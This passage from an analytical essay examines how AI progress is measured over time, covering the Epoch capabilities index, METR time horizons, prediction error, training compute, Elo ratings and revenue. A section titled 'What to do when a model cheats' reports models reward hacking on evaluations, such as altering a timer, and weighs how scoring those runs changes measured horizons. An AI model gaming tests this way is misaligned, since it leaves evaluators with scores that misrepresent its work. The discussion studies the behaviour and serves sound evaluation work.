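Using a single capability score assumes that a better model is better at everything. This is roughly true of current AI models, which is why the ECI predicts benchmark scores as well as it does. The exceptions vary by model family. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified, the programming test, than the index predicted, and several did worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

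Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found that two patterns accounted for most of the variation in nearly the same data. One was close to the general capability that the ECI measures. He called the other "Claudiness", meaning strong programming with weaker vision and mathematics. If Epoch AI added more programming tests, models with that profile would probably rise in the index without having improved.

The balance of tests also depends on how researchers divide them. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even if the questions and answers stayed the same. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which help show where a model is strong but not how much each subject should count in the general score.

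Researchers outside Epoch AI have tried giving each model four scores instead of one. They call these fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (working through long tasks), and "legacy QA" (mostly older question-and-answer tests). They also included groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. The four scores predicted held-out results much better than a single score did.

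The data alone could not determine the four skills. The researchers counted each model's reasoning settings separately, which left only 6% of the grid filled, and repeated runs of the program produced different sets of skills. To get a consistent answer, they had to assume that experts are at least as good as average people at everything and that each new model in a family probably improves on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the groups of people and 18 older or smaller models differently on the agentic scale. The assumption about model families is reasonable for filling gaps, but it is awkward in a record meant to show whether and how fast new models improve.

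A temperature average also depends on weights, but climate scientists can weight each place by its area. There is no comparable rule for how much mathematics and programming should each count toward capability. The general score is most trustworthy when models improve at most things together, just as the choice of averaging rule matters little when nearly every region warms.

### Tests designed around the models

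Benchmark designers write new tests around what the best models can almost do, whereas weather stations do not choose thermometers according to how much the climate has warmed. Lewis thinks this could distort the index, because the tests may change along with the models they measure.

Suppose each new test covers a narrower range of difficulty than the last, so that scores rise faster for the same improvement. The ECI corrects for this by estimating a steeper slope for each new test, but it exaggerates the improvement if its estimate is too low. For example, if a model's odds of success rise by a factor of $e^3$ on a test with a slope of 6, its capability has risen by 0.5 units. If the slope is estimated at 5, the ECI shows a gain of 0.6 units.

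According to Lewis, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. Many of them test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which the models of that period were particularly good at. He suspects that this contributed to the index's faster rise since 2024, which is plausible and fits the data, but he doesn't claim to have established it. Steeper slopes alone don't prove that the index is distorted, because estimating slopes is part of the method.

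In the first of two checks, Ho and colleagues recalculated the index 100 times, each time leaving out a random group of benchmarks. The median pace was 0.54 units a year, nearly the same as the 0.55 from the full set, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. No single benchmark therefore determines the trend. But this check would not reveal a shift that most new benchmarks share, just as comparing a weather station with its neighbours cannot reveal an error that affects all of them.

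The second check compared benchmarks that AI companies report in their publicity with benchmarks they do not. If companies tuned their models to the publicized benchmarks, the models should look more capable on them. The models did score higher there, by 0.12 units, which is between two and three months of progress at the estimated pace. But the difference could be chance, because gaps of that size were fairly common when the researchers split the benchmarks at random. The random splits resemble Regnault's test of whether thermometers of one type agree, and they suggest that capability estimates from two halves of the collection can differ by a couple of months of progress.

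### The same problem in schools

For decades, education researchers have linked tests of increasing difficulty to follow pupils' progress through school. They put the tests for successive years on one scale, a process called vertical scaling. Tests for neighbouring years share some questions, which connect the tests as shared models connect benchmarks.

Some methods make children's progress appear to slow as they move up through school, others make it appear to accelerate, and there is little outside evidence to decide between them. Part of the difficulty is that mathematics is mainly arithmetic for young children and includes algebra later, so a single scale measures two somewhat different skills as if they were different levels of the same skill. AI benchmarks have changed similarly, from answering short questions to completing long programming tasks.

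Schools also have far better data. A large school test may have hundreds of questions, each answered by thousands of pupils. The ECI covers around fifty benchmarks and two hundred models, and most models have scores on only a minority of the benchmarks. Even with such data, education researchers cannot agree on whether progress speeds up or slows down, so small changes in the slope of the ECI deserve caution.

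### Where the record is thin

The missing scores matter most at the two ends of the record. When a benchmark is new, nearly every model scores close to zero, on the flat part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think this makes their method overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

Ho and colleagues start their main analysis in 2023 because only a handful of earlier models had enough scores. When they included the older data, the estimated pace fell from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year. The estimated step was 0.6 units from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 1.0 from GPT-4 to GPT-5, although many people had found the earlier step more impressive. They suggest that people may have noticed the later step less because many other models came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but also that the estimates for early models are unreliable. The index can't be used to determine which explanation is right.

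In practice, the ECI covers about three and a half years. It is good evidence that AI models improved greatly over that period on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, and no reasonable choice of anchor or curve would reverse that finding. It would probably also show a large and lasting change of pace. A moderate change is much harder to confirm, because a shift in the tests could produce one. Steps on the index have a fixed meaning only if the tests keep behaving in the same way. Epoch AI says in its comparison of GPT-4 and GPT-5 that "there is no single, objective measure" of long-term improvement.

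### Running old models on new tests

AI researchers can run a new test on any old model they can still access, whereas climate scientists cannot measure the air of 1900 with a modern thermometer. Researchers can therefore fill in missing benchmark scores years later, creating the overlap between benchmarks that the designers did not provide.

For comparing old and new models, a test with a wide range of difficulty is more useful than the hardest new test, on which most old models would score zero. With the slope and difficulty that Epoch AI gives for WeirdML, a model at GPT-4's level in the index should score about 18%, and one at Claude Fable 5's level about 80%. Both scores are far enough from 0% and 100% to be informative, so a single test could compare the frontier of March 2023 with that of June 2026 without any links in between. On ARC-AGI, with its steeper slope, the same two models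 should score about 2% and 97%.

Old models cannot have memorised a test written after their training ended, though newer models might have. For a fair comparison, researchers would still need to run old and new models in the same basic set-up, because old models handle less text at a time and may not work with modern testing software. This set-up may keep the new models from doing their best.

The larger obstacle is that outside researchers lose access to older models. Most frontier models run only on their makers' computers, and the makers withdraw them when newer ones replace them. Companies such as Meta have published the weights of some models, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone with a copy can keep running those models. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the ECI's two fixed points, from its own public service in October 2025. Outside researchers can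 no longer freely test that model, whereas thermometer makers could always test their instruments in melting ice.

In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This makes it possible to test them again later, but it does not give outsiders the right to do so. For a long-run record, evaluators would need access on request to the stored models and to the settings and software used in the original tests. Without that access, they have to run each model on a wide range of tests, including some that are still too hard for it, before its maker withdraws it, and keep its full answers for later rescoring.

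## The length of tasks that AI can complete

The size of a point on the Epoch index depends on its two anchor models. METR reports a model's time horizon in minutes of human work, which researchers can measure by timing people on tasks, without reference to any AI model. No other widely used measure of AI capability comes as close to having a physical unit, so METR's trend line should be the most likely to keep a fixed meaning over time.

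### How METR times people and models

METR starts by timing people on self-contained tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a program can score. The people are professionals in those fields with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI models, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible.

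METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts at each task. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is $\sqrt{1 \times 4} = 2$ hours. A single slow person raises the geometric mean less than the ordinary mean, which would be 2.5 hours here. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.

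Next, METR runs the model on the same tasks. It connects the model to software that gives it tools, tests the set-up on a few practice tasks, and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then gives the model six attempts at each task in a separate, larger set, for about 1,000 runs in total. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated and check that it could produce enough text to finish before reaching its limit. The process usually takes at least a week or two per model.

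METR chooses software to suit each model, whereas ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every model. METR's choice gives each model a fair chance to perform well, but part of the difference between two models' horizons may come from the software.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, the S-shape that also describes benchmark scores, to predict success from the logarithm of human time. In terms of odds, the curve is

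$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{H}{t}\right)^{k}.$$

Here $p$ is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people time $t$, $H$ is its 50% time horizon, and $k$ sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $H$, the odds of success are 1, a 50% chance.

The Epoch index uses nearly the same formula, but it infers each benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores. METR's method bases difficulty on how long people take to complete each task, so a new model's results cannot change a task's difficulty rating.

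### One model's curve

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. METR's first estimates gave it a horizon of 289 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. An 80% chance means odds of 4, so

$$4 = \left(\frac{289}{27}\right)^{k},$$

which gives $k \approx 0.585$. With this slope, doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by a third. The curve then predicts these success rates:

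| Time the task takes people | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 92% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

Because the curve falls slowly, a model's horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. Extending this curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and because a few broken tasks could greatly change the result.

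The slow fall also makes the 50% point hard to locate. If Opus 4.5's chance of completing a 289-minute task were 55% instead of 50%, with the same slope, its horizon would be 407 minutes, about 40% longer.

A model's success rate on individual tasks as long as its 50% horizon can be well above or below 50%. METR originally gave GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

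The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often take it for the length of time a model can work alone. AI models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Repeating a task does not make it longer. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since 1,000 people could share the work. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

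### How the readings changed from 2025 to late 2026

When METR published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* in March 2025, the best models almost always succeeded at tasks that took people less than four minutes, and rarely at tasks that took more than about four hours. The test suite was well suited to measuring those models. But most of the tasks used for the original time-horizon estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, so the suite had few tasks that were too hard for a model like Opus 4.5.

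In January 2026 METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1, with a larger task suite and new software for running it. The new version raised the estimate of Opus 4.5's horizon from 289 to 320 minutes. METR (2026) did not rerun any model from before 2023, so to compare the whole trend it joined the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to the new estimates for later models. In the joined series, the horizon doubled every 196 days, the same as in the old series.

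This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the two series share their first three points. Those points are much earlier than the others, so they strongly influence the slope. The models that METR ran on both suites provide a better check, because they give an overlap between the old instrument and the new one.

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from taking an extreme shape when data are scarce. Such a penalty can make the curve too flat, so that it falls to 50% at too long a task length. For example, if Opus 4.5 still had a 71% chance on a one-hour task but the slope were 0.5, its horizon would be about 380 minutes. Models that succeed on most of the suite are most prone to this kind of error, because few tasks are long enough to show where the curve should cross 50%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on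 time horizon results* (2026) put the effect of the correction at up to 20% for recent models.

Opus 4.5 therefore has had three different readings:

| Version | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Original suite, December 2025 | 289 minutes |
| Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | 320 minutes |
| After the correction, March 2026 | 293 minutes |

If horizons double every four months, each of these revisions equals two to three weeks of progress. Measured this way, they are about as small as the last revision of the carbon dioxide scale. The correction's largest reduction, 20%, equals five to six weeks.

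The uncertainty of a single reading is much larger than the revisions. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, equal to more than a year of progress if task length doubles every four months. METR's David Rein, quoted by Lee, called the measurement "extremely noisy."

The uncertainty grew because METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes. Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few remained that could set an upper limit on its estimate. Cotra, who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the suite has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that the human completion times for long tasks are more often guesses.

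Within months, the task suite could no longer reliably test Cotra's own forecast. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of roughly 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks, the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 made her forecast look too low. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Almost all of Cotra's range was above that limit, so the suite could show that models were approaching the range but couldn't reliably distinguish a 20-hour horizon from a 40-hour one.

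In June METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and described the resulting figures as not robust. By then the task suite was of little further use for measuring horizons at 50% success, although it could still be useful at a stricter threshold. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives Mythos Preview a horizon of about four hours at 80% success, which is well within the range of the tasks. Tracking the 80% horizon could therefore extend a long-run record for some time, until models became reliable even on the longest tasks.

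METR published a more thorough solution on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on a new suite, TH2, and METR now puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The suite includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. This allows it to measure more capable models, but the human times for such tasks are harder to establish. Having five people attempt a month-long task means paying for five months of skilled work, and some of the five may fail. An expert's estimate is much cheaper, but then the task's difficulty is no longer based on measured times.

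### Whether a human minute is a fixed unit

How much work people do in a minute depends on who they are. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's results rest on an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of its staff's own peers. METR replies that the people it hires are skilled professionals, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. People with such strong qualifications are not necessarily typical.

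An unusual group of people would not by itself distort the trend. If METR had hired people who were twice as fast at everything, every human time would have halved, and so would every horizon. Opus 4.5's first horizon estimate would have been about 145 minutes. But the ratio between any two horizons would have stayed the same, and so would the doubling time. Temperature anomalies have a similar advantage, because a thermometer that always reads half a degree too high gives the same anomalies as a correct one.

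The trend changes only if the error grows or shrinks with the length of the task. METR's treatment of background knowledge could cause such an error. The people it hires know little about a project beforehand, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. It says its times are probably too long for someone who already knows the work. Naam reports estimates that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast.

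If insiders were faster by the same factor on every task, the horizons would be shorter but would double at the same rate. But suppose their advantage grew with task length, so that an insider needed $t^{0.8}$ minutes for a task that took METR's people $t$ minutes. The insider would finish a 10-minute task in about 6 minutes and a 1,000-minute task in about 250. A horizon of $H$ minutes would become $H^{0.8}$ in insiders' minutes, so the logarithm of the horizon would rise only 0.8 times as fast. A doubling time of 3.6 months would become $3.6/0.8 = 4.5$ months.

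This is quite a strong assumption, since it makes insiders 1.6 times as fast on the short task and four times as fast on the long one, but it lengthens the doubling time by only a quarter. An error in the human times seriously distorts the trend only if it is large and closely related to task length.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much uncertain human times matter. METR treats each task's human time as exact, even if it comes from one or two attempts. The reanalysis carried the uncertainty through to the horizons and found that:

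- the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis;
- the uncertainty ranges of the horizons widened by 14%;
- a shared error as large as the typical spread between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3;
- taking account of people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%.

METR estimates how long a task takes people by averaging only the times from successful attempts. If one person finishes a task in two hours and two others give up after six, METR would record two hours, although a typical professional would need longer. Correcting for the failed attempts would increase the task's estimated length and give longer horizons to the models that can complete it.

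ErnestScribbler is a pseudonym, and AI wrote practically all of the analysis code, so another check would be useful. But the arithmetic would lead one to expect this pattern, in which the level is uncertain and the trend is much steadier.

The analysis could not test one potentially important bias. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the times for easy ones, and progress would look slower than it is. Suppose the recorded times were $t^{0.8}$, where $t$ is the time the same group of people would have taken on every task. Correcting them would shorten a doubling time of 3.6 months to 2.9. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check. There is some reason to check, because METR says that the people who attempted its software tasks had more experience than those who did the machine-learning and cybersecurity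 tasks. If one of these fields makes up a larger share of the long tasks than of the short ones, the experience of the people timed would vary with task length.

Human task times may also depend on when METR collects them. METR can reuse the recorded times for old tasks, but new tasks require new people or new estimates. Programmers hired in 2026 have had more practice with AI assistants than those hired in 2024, and less practice without them. If their speed on METR's tasks has changed, an hour in the new suite represents a different amount of work than an hour in the old one. METR could measure the difference by timing some of the new people on old tasks.

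Other researchers can recompute the horizons because METR publishes its analysis code and raw data. But they mostly reprocess the same data, like the temperature groups that share an archive of sea temperatures measured by ships. An independent team with its own tasks and workers would provide a stronger test of the trend.

### Tidy tasks, mostly in software

Witkin's other main complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic. He points to differences from ordinary work that METR itself listed in its 2025 paper. A program must be able to score every task, which leaves less room for judgement. No task involves cooperating or competing with others. Few require careful use of a limited resource or penalize mistakes. He concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

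METR accepts much of this. In its original study, AI models did worse on messier tasks, and in later work, their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on a program's score. METR also says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could do all jobs, since most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can check. The objection is therefore strong against reading the horizon as a forecast of unemployment, but weaker against using it only to compare models on a stated kind of task.

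In response to concerns about its focus on software, METR says it has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. If so, a statement such as "AI has a time horizon of 12 hours" is incomplete without the kind of work, just as a temperature is incomplete without a place. Naam finds that horizons on AI companies' own research work are far shorter than METR's.

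Some of the tasks in METR's November update require judgement, which addresses part of the complaint. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

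One likely reason for the gap is how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. This works well in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer at once. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

These results are so far of little use for estimating how quickly models' judgement is improving. The score is zero if METR's staff find no AI-designed test useful, so models could become considerably better at designing tests before it rises. Staff would detect progress earlier if they ranked the designs or compared them with designs by people.

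Judgement tasks also make a single horizon harder to interpret. If a model completed 70% of eight-hour programming tasks and 10% of eight-hour judgement tasks, it would succeed 40% of the time on a suite with equal numbers of each, and 55% of the time on a suite with three times as many programming tasks as judgement tasks. The first rate is below 50% and the second is above it, so METR would put the model's horizon below eight hours on the first suite and above eight hours on the second. Measuring tasks in minutes of human work therefore does not remove the weighting problem that the Epoch index has. Reporting a separate horizon for each kind of task would at least keep readers from mistaking a change in the mix of tasks for a change in the models.

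### What to do when a model cheats

A model can sometimes get a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to make a program run faster might alter the timer. METR looks for reward hacking using keyword searches, language models and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious runs before METR decides whether to change their scores.

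The decision can make a large difference. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks that take people eight hours. It succeeds honestly in 40, cheats in 10 and fails in 50. With the same slope as Opus 4.5's curve, three ways of treating the cheating give these horizons:

| Treatment of the 10 runs | Success rate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40% | 4 hours |
| Leave them out | 44% | 5.5 hours |
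| Count them as successes | 50% | 8 hours |

If a model cheats in some runs, counting those runs as successes defeats the purpose of the test. Counting them as failures makes sense for measuring how much useful work the model does, but it may understate capability, since the model might have been able to finish the task without cheating. Leaving them out assumes that the model would have succeeded in them as often as in its other runs, but models may well cheat most on the tasks that are hardest for them.

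For measuring the trend, using the same rule for handling cheating throughout matters more than finding the ideal rule. If every model cheated equally often, the choice of rule would mostly change the level of the horizons. But if newer models cheat more often, or hide it better, the choice also affects how fast the horizons appear to grow. With complete records of the runs, METR could apply a better detection method to both old and new models.

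### Equal ratios and equal steps

Lewis accepts that time horizons have a meaningful unit but doubts that it is a unit of capability. He argues that the time humans need for a task may grow exponentially with its difficulty, in which case steady gains in capability could produce exponential growth in horizons.

A combination lock shows how this can happen. Someone who tries every combination needs at most 1,000 attempts for a lock with three dials, 10,000 for one with four and 100,000 for one with five. Suppose a machine can open three-dial locks this year, four-dial locks next year and five-dial locks the year after. Its ability grows by the same amount each year when measured in dials, but tenfold each year when measured in the time a person would need.

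In general, suppose the human time for a task of difficulty $D$ is

$$t = t_0 e^{cD},$$

where $t_0$ and $c$ are constants. A model whose capability $C$ matches a difficulty of $D$ then has a horizon of $t_0 e^{cC}$. If $C$ rises by the same amount every year, the horizon grows by the same factor every year. Thomson's two temperature scales differed in the same way, since one was the logarithm of the other.

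The Epoch index gives the idea some support. Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so steady gains on the index appear as exponential growth in horizons.

METR claims less than many people do when they cite its chart. It presents the horizon as a measure of how difficult the tasks are for people. In its summary of the 2025 paper, it called the growth of capabilities very rapid "in some sense" and said that the link to real-world impact was unclear. Lewis's argument is only against inferring capability as a whole from the length of tasks.

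If human time grew exponentially with difficulty at a constant rate, the logarithm of the horizon would at least be an interval scale, so every doubling of the horizon would represent the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using data from 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Fithian replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve made of joined pieces, and used item response theory to estimate how difficult the tasks were for the models.

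The straight line fits well over most of the range, but the difficulty for AI hardly rises across tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's estimates also predict held-out results better.

Human time is therefore an uneven scale, as the water thermometer was. Lee gives GPT-4 a horizon of 4 minutes and o1, released 21 months later, a horizon of 40 minutes. Nearly all of that tenfold rise lies in the flat stretch of the curve, so it may have required a smaller improvement than it appears to on the chart. The next tenfold rise, to almost seven hours, lies where the curve is steeper, and any comparison of the pace of the two periods needs to account for this difference.

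Fithian's conversion makes the steps more nearly equal, but it gives up some of METR's main advantage. It bases a task's difficulty for AI on the results of the 26 models, so the conversion could change when researchers add models with different strengths, while METR's human times would not. Fithian suggests publishing the horizons with plots showing how well human time predicts success, especially as suites add longer tasks. These plots would show whether there is another flat stretch above 16 hours, where the original suite had too few tasks to reveal one.

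## Measures without a ceiling

METR's original suite ran short of hard tasks about a year after publication. Several other quantities can keep rising or falling without anyone writing harder questions, and five of them are candidates for a long-run record:

| Measure | Unit | Start of the record | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on text | Average error per token | 2022, in OpenAI's series | Anyone with both the text and the model |
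| Training compute | Arithmetic operations | 1950s, by estimate | Developers, and outsiders roughly |
| Elo rating | Odds of winning | 1970 for international chess, 2023 for chatbots | Anyone with the results |
| Revenue | Money | Early 2020s for chatbots | Auditors |
| Company work logs | Success rate by length of task | January 2026 | The company |

### Prediction error on text

Developers begin training a language model by having it predict the next token, or piece of text, across an enormous collection of documents. They call this stage pretraining. To measure how well the model predicts, they give it text that they kept out of training and record the probability $p_i$ it assigned to each token that actually came next. The average error over $N$ tokens is

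$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i.$$

This is the log-perplexity $L$, also known as cross-entropy loss, and lower is better. The model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among $e^L$ equally likely tokens, which is 2.7 tokens at a loss of 0.99 and 2.1 at 0.76.

Developers rarely published such figures for leading models until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released a series in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and the newest models less than 0.8. The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki expects the measure to stay informative as benchmarks are introduced and retired.

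The error per token depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose one tokenizer splits a 4,000-byte file into 1,000 tokens and another into 900. Two models that predict the file equally well, with a total error of 900 nats (about 1,300 bits), would score 0.90 and 1.00 nats per token. Dividing by bytes instead gives both models an error of about 0.32 bits per byte. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI's series may not correct for a change of tokenizer after GPT-4. If the newer tokenizer splits the code into fewer tokens, the series understates the improvement.

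Most outsiders can't check the series because they have neither the code nor the models as they were before further training. Microsoft is an exception. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its own MAI-2 Base on the same code with the same tokenizer and reported 0.819, close to the score of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Mowshowitz writes that Toby Ord worries the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

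Prediction error also misses much of what has made models better. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have about the same prediction error. Yet GPT-5 already scores more than 20 points above GPT-4 on the Epoch index. Mowshowitz attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to later stages of training and to models that reason before answering. Mint's *Explained* lists this limitation among Pachocki's own caveats, since reasoning step by step greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its prediction error. A record based on prediction error would have shown almost no progress at OpenAI from 2023 to late 2025, except for GPT-4.5, a larger model.

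Equal drops in error don't necessarily mean equal gains either. No model can predict every token, so the error has a floor above zero, but nobody knows where it is. If the floor is 0.60, a fall from 0.99 to 0.91 removes about a fifth of the avoidable error, and a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half. If the floor is 0.30, they remove 12% and 17%. Pachocki expects small drops near the floor to bring larger leaps in intelligence. He also expects new capabilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be. We could therefore learn little about what models could do from a forecast of the score.

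Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on this score, that they won't cross until they can monitor their models better. A company near a limit would then have a reason to report a worse score than its true one, though companies are usually tempted to make their benchmark scores look better.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform to train a model. For a standard language model, pretraining takes about

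$$C \approx 6ND$$

operations, where $N$ is the number of weights in the model and $D$ is the number of tokens of training text. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which comes to roughly $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations.

Training compute is a count with a true zero and no upper limit, and it doesn't depend on any test. A record of it could also start earlier than the Keeling curve. Time magazine attributes much of the progress of the past 70 years to researchers training AI systems with more computing power.

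Compute is the AI measure most like the carbon dioxide record, because both track a cause rather than its effect. The comparison fails because doubling the carbon dioxide in the air has nearly the same heating effect whenever it happens, while developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less compute. Suppose compute grows fivefold each year and better algorithms halve the amount needed each year. The combined effect is the same as a tenfold yearly increase in compute. If algorithms then began cutting the amount needed to a quarter each year, the combined effect would rise to twentyfold, but the compute record would still show fivefold growth.

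Globaia reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation.

The other weakness is that most leading developers now withhold their training compute. OpenAI published the size of GPT-3 and of its training data in 2020, but didn't disclose the training compute of GPT-4 in 2023. Outsiders can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, their speed, the share of that speed actually used and the length of the training run. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform $10^{15}$ operations a second, running at 40% of capacity for 90 days, perform about $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations. But outsiders often don't know how long a run lasted, and if this one lasted 45 days, the estimate is double the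 true figure.

Estimates for the whole industry are easier to make. Epoch AI (2026) finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also tracks chip shipments. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips with the combined computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100s, twice as much as in the previous quarter.

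Chip shipments can't show how a company divides its chips between training and serving customers, or among its models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post about its own research, gives an example. In August OpenAI restricted work on Astra for security reasons. Within a week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. The total hardly changed, so a record of total compute would not have shown the cut.

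### Ratings from head-to-head contests

Arpad Elo designed his rating system for chess players. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, A's expected score against B is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}},$$

where a win counts 1 and a draw counts a half. A player who is 200 points ahead should score about 76%. After each game, both ratings move in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores. If the maximum change is 20 points, this favourite gains 4.8 points for a win and loses 15.2 for a defeat.

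In a game without draws, each additional 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, whether the players are weak or strong. Researchers can produce the same kind of rating from benchmarks by treating each question as an opponent, which is close to what the Epoch index does.

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so players' ratings are comparable only if a chain of games connects the players. If two groups never play each other, adding 300 points to everyone in one group doesn't change the prediction for any game they play. A long record therefore needs old players to stay in the pool. This is easy in computer chess, because a program from 2005 still plays as it did then, but harder with AI models that their makers have withdrawn.

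Since 2023 the website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has rated AI models by showing people two anonymous answers and asking which they prefer. The ratings give the odds that voters will prefer one model's answer to another's, and voters may prefer a long or flattering answer to a correct one. If most questions are easy enough for both models to answer well, the votes split almost evenly even if one model is much better at hard problems.

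Even when a contest has an objective winner, its results measure little beyond the odds of winning. A model that beats another in 999 out of 1,000 programming contests has odds of 999 to 1, but that doesn't make it 999 times as good at programming. It may make only slightly fewer mistakes.

The best chess programs make so few serious mistakes that their games from the normal starting position nearly always end in draws. Suppose the stronger of two programs wins 2% of its games and draws the rest. It scores 51%, which gives it a lead of only 7 Elo points. Organisers of computer tournaments therefore start games from unbalanced positions, to give one side a real chance of winning. If the stronger program then wins 20%, draws 75% and loses 5%, it scores 57.5%, and its lead over the same opponent grows to 53 points. The rating scale has no upper limit, but performance at chess may well have one,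 since a program that never makes a losing mistake can't be beaten.

### Revenue and other economic measures

Lewis considers economic indicators the least bad summary of AI in general. The case for them follows from his second link, between a measured skill and what people care about. Customers supply much of that link by paying for what is useful to them. Their spending also determines how much programming counts relative to law or translation, which an index-maker has to decide more or less arbitrarily. Money also has a true zero and no upper limit.

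But revenue is price multiplied by quantity, and AI prices have changed a lot. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. If a company cuts its price to a tenth and sells five times as much, its revenue halves even though its customers get five times as much work from AI. Economists correct for price changes with an index, but to build one for AI they would have to judge how much better this year's model is than last year's, which is what revenue was supposed to measure.

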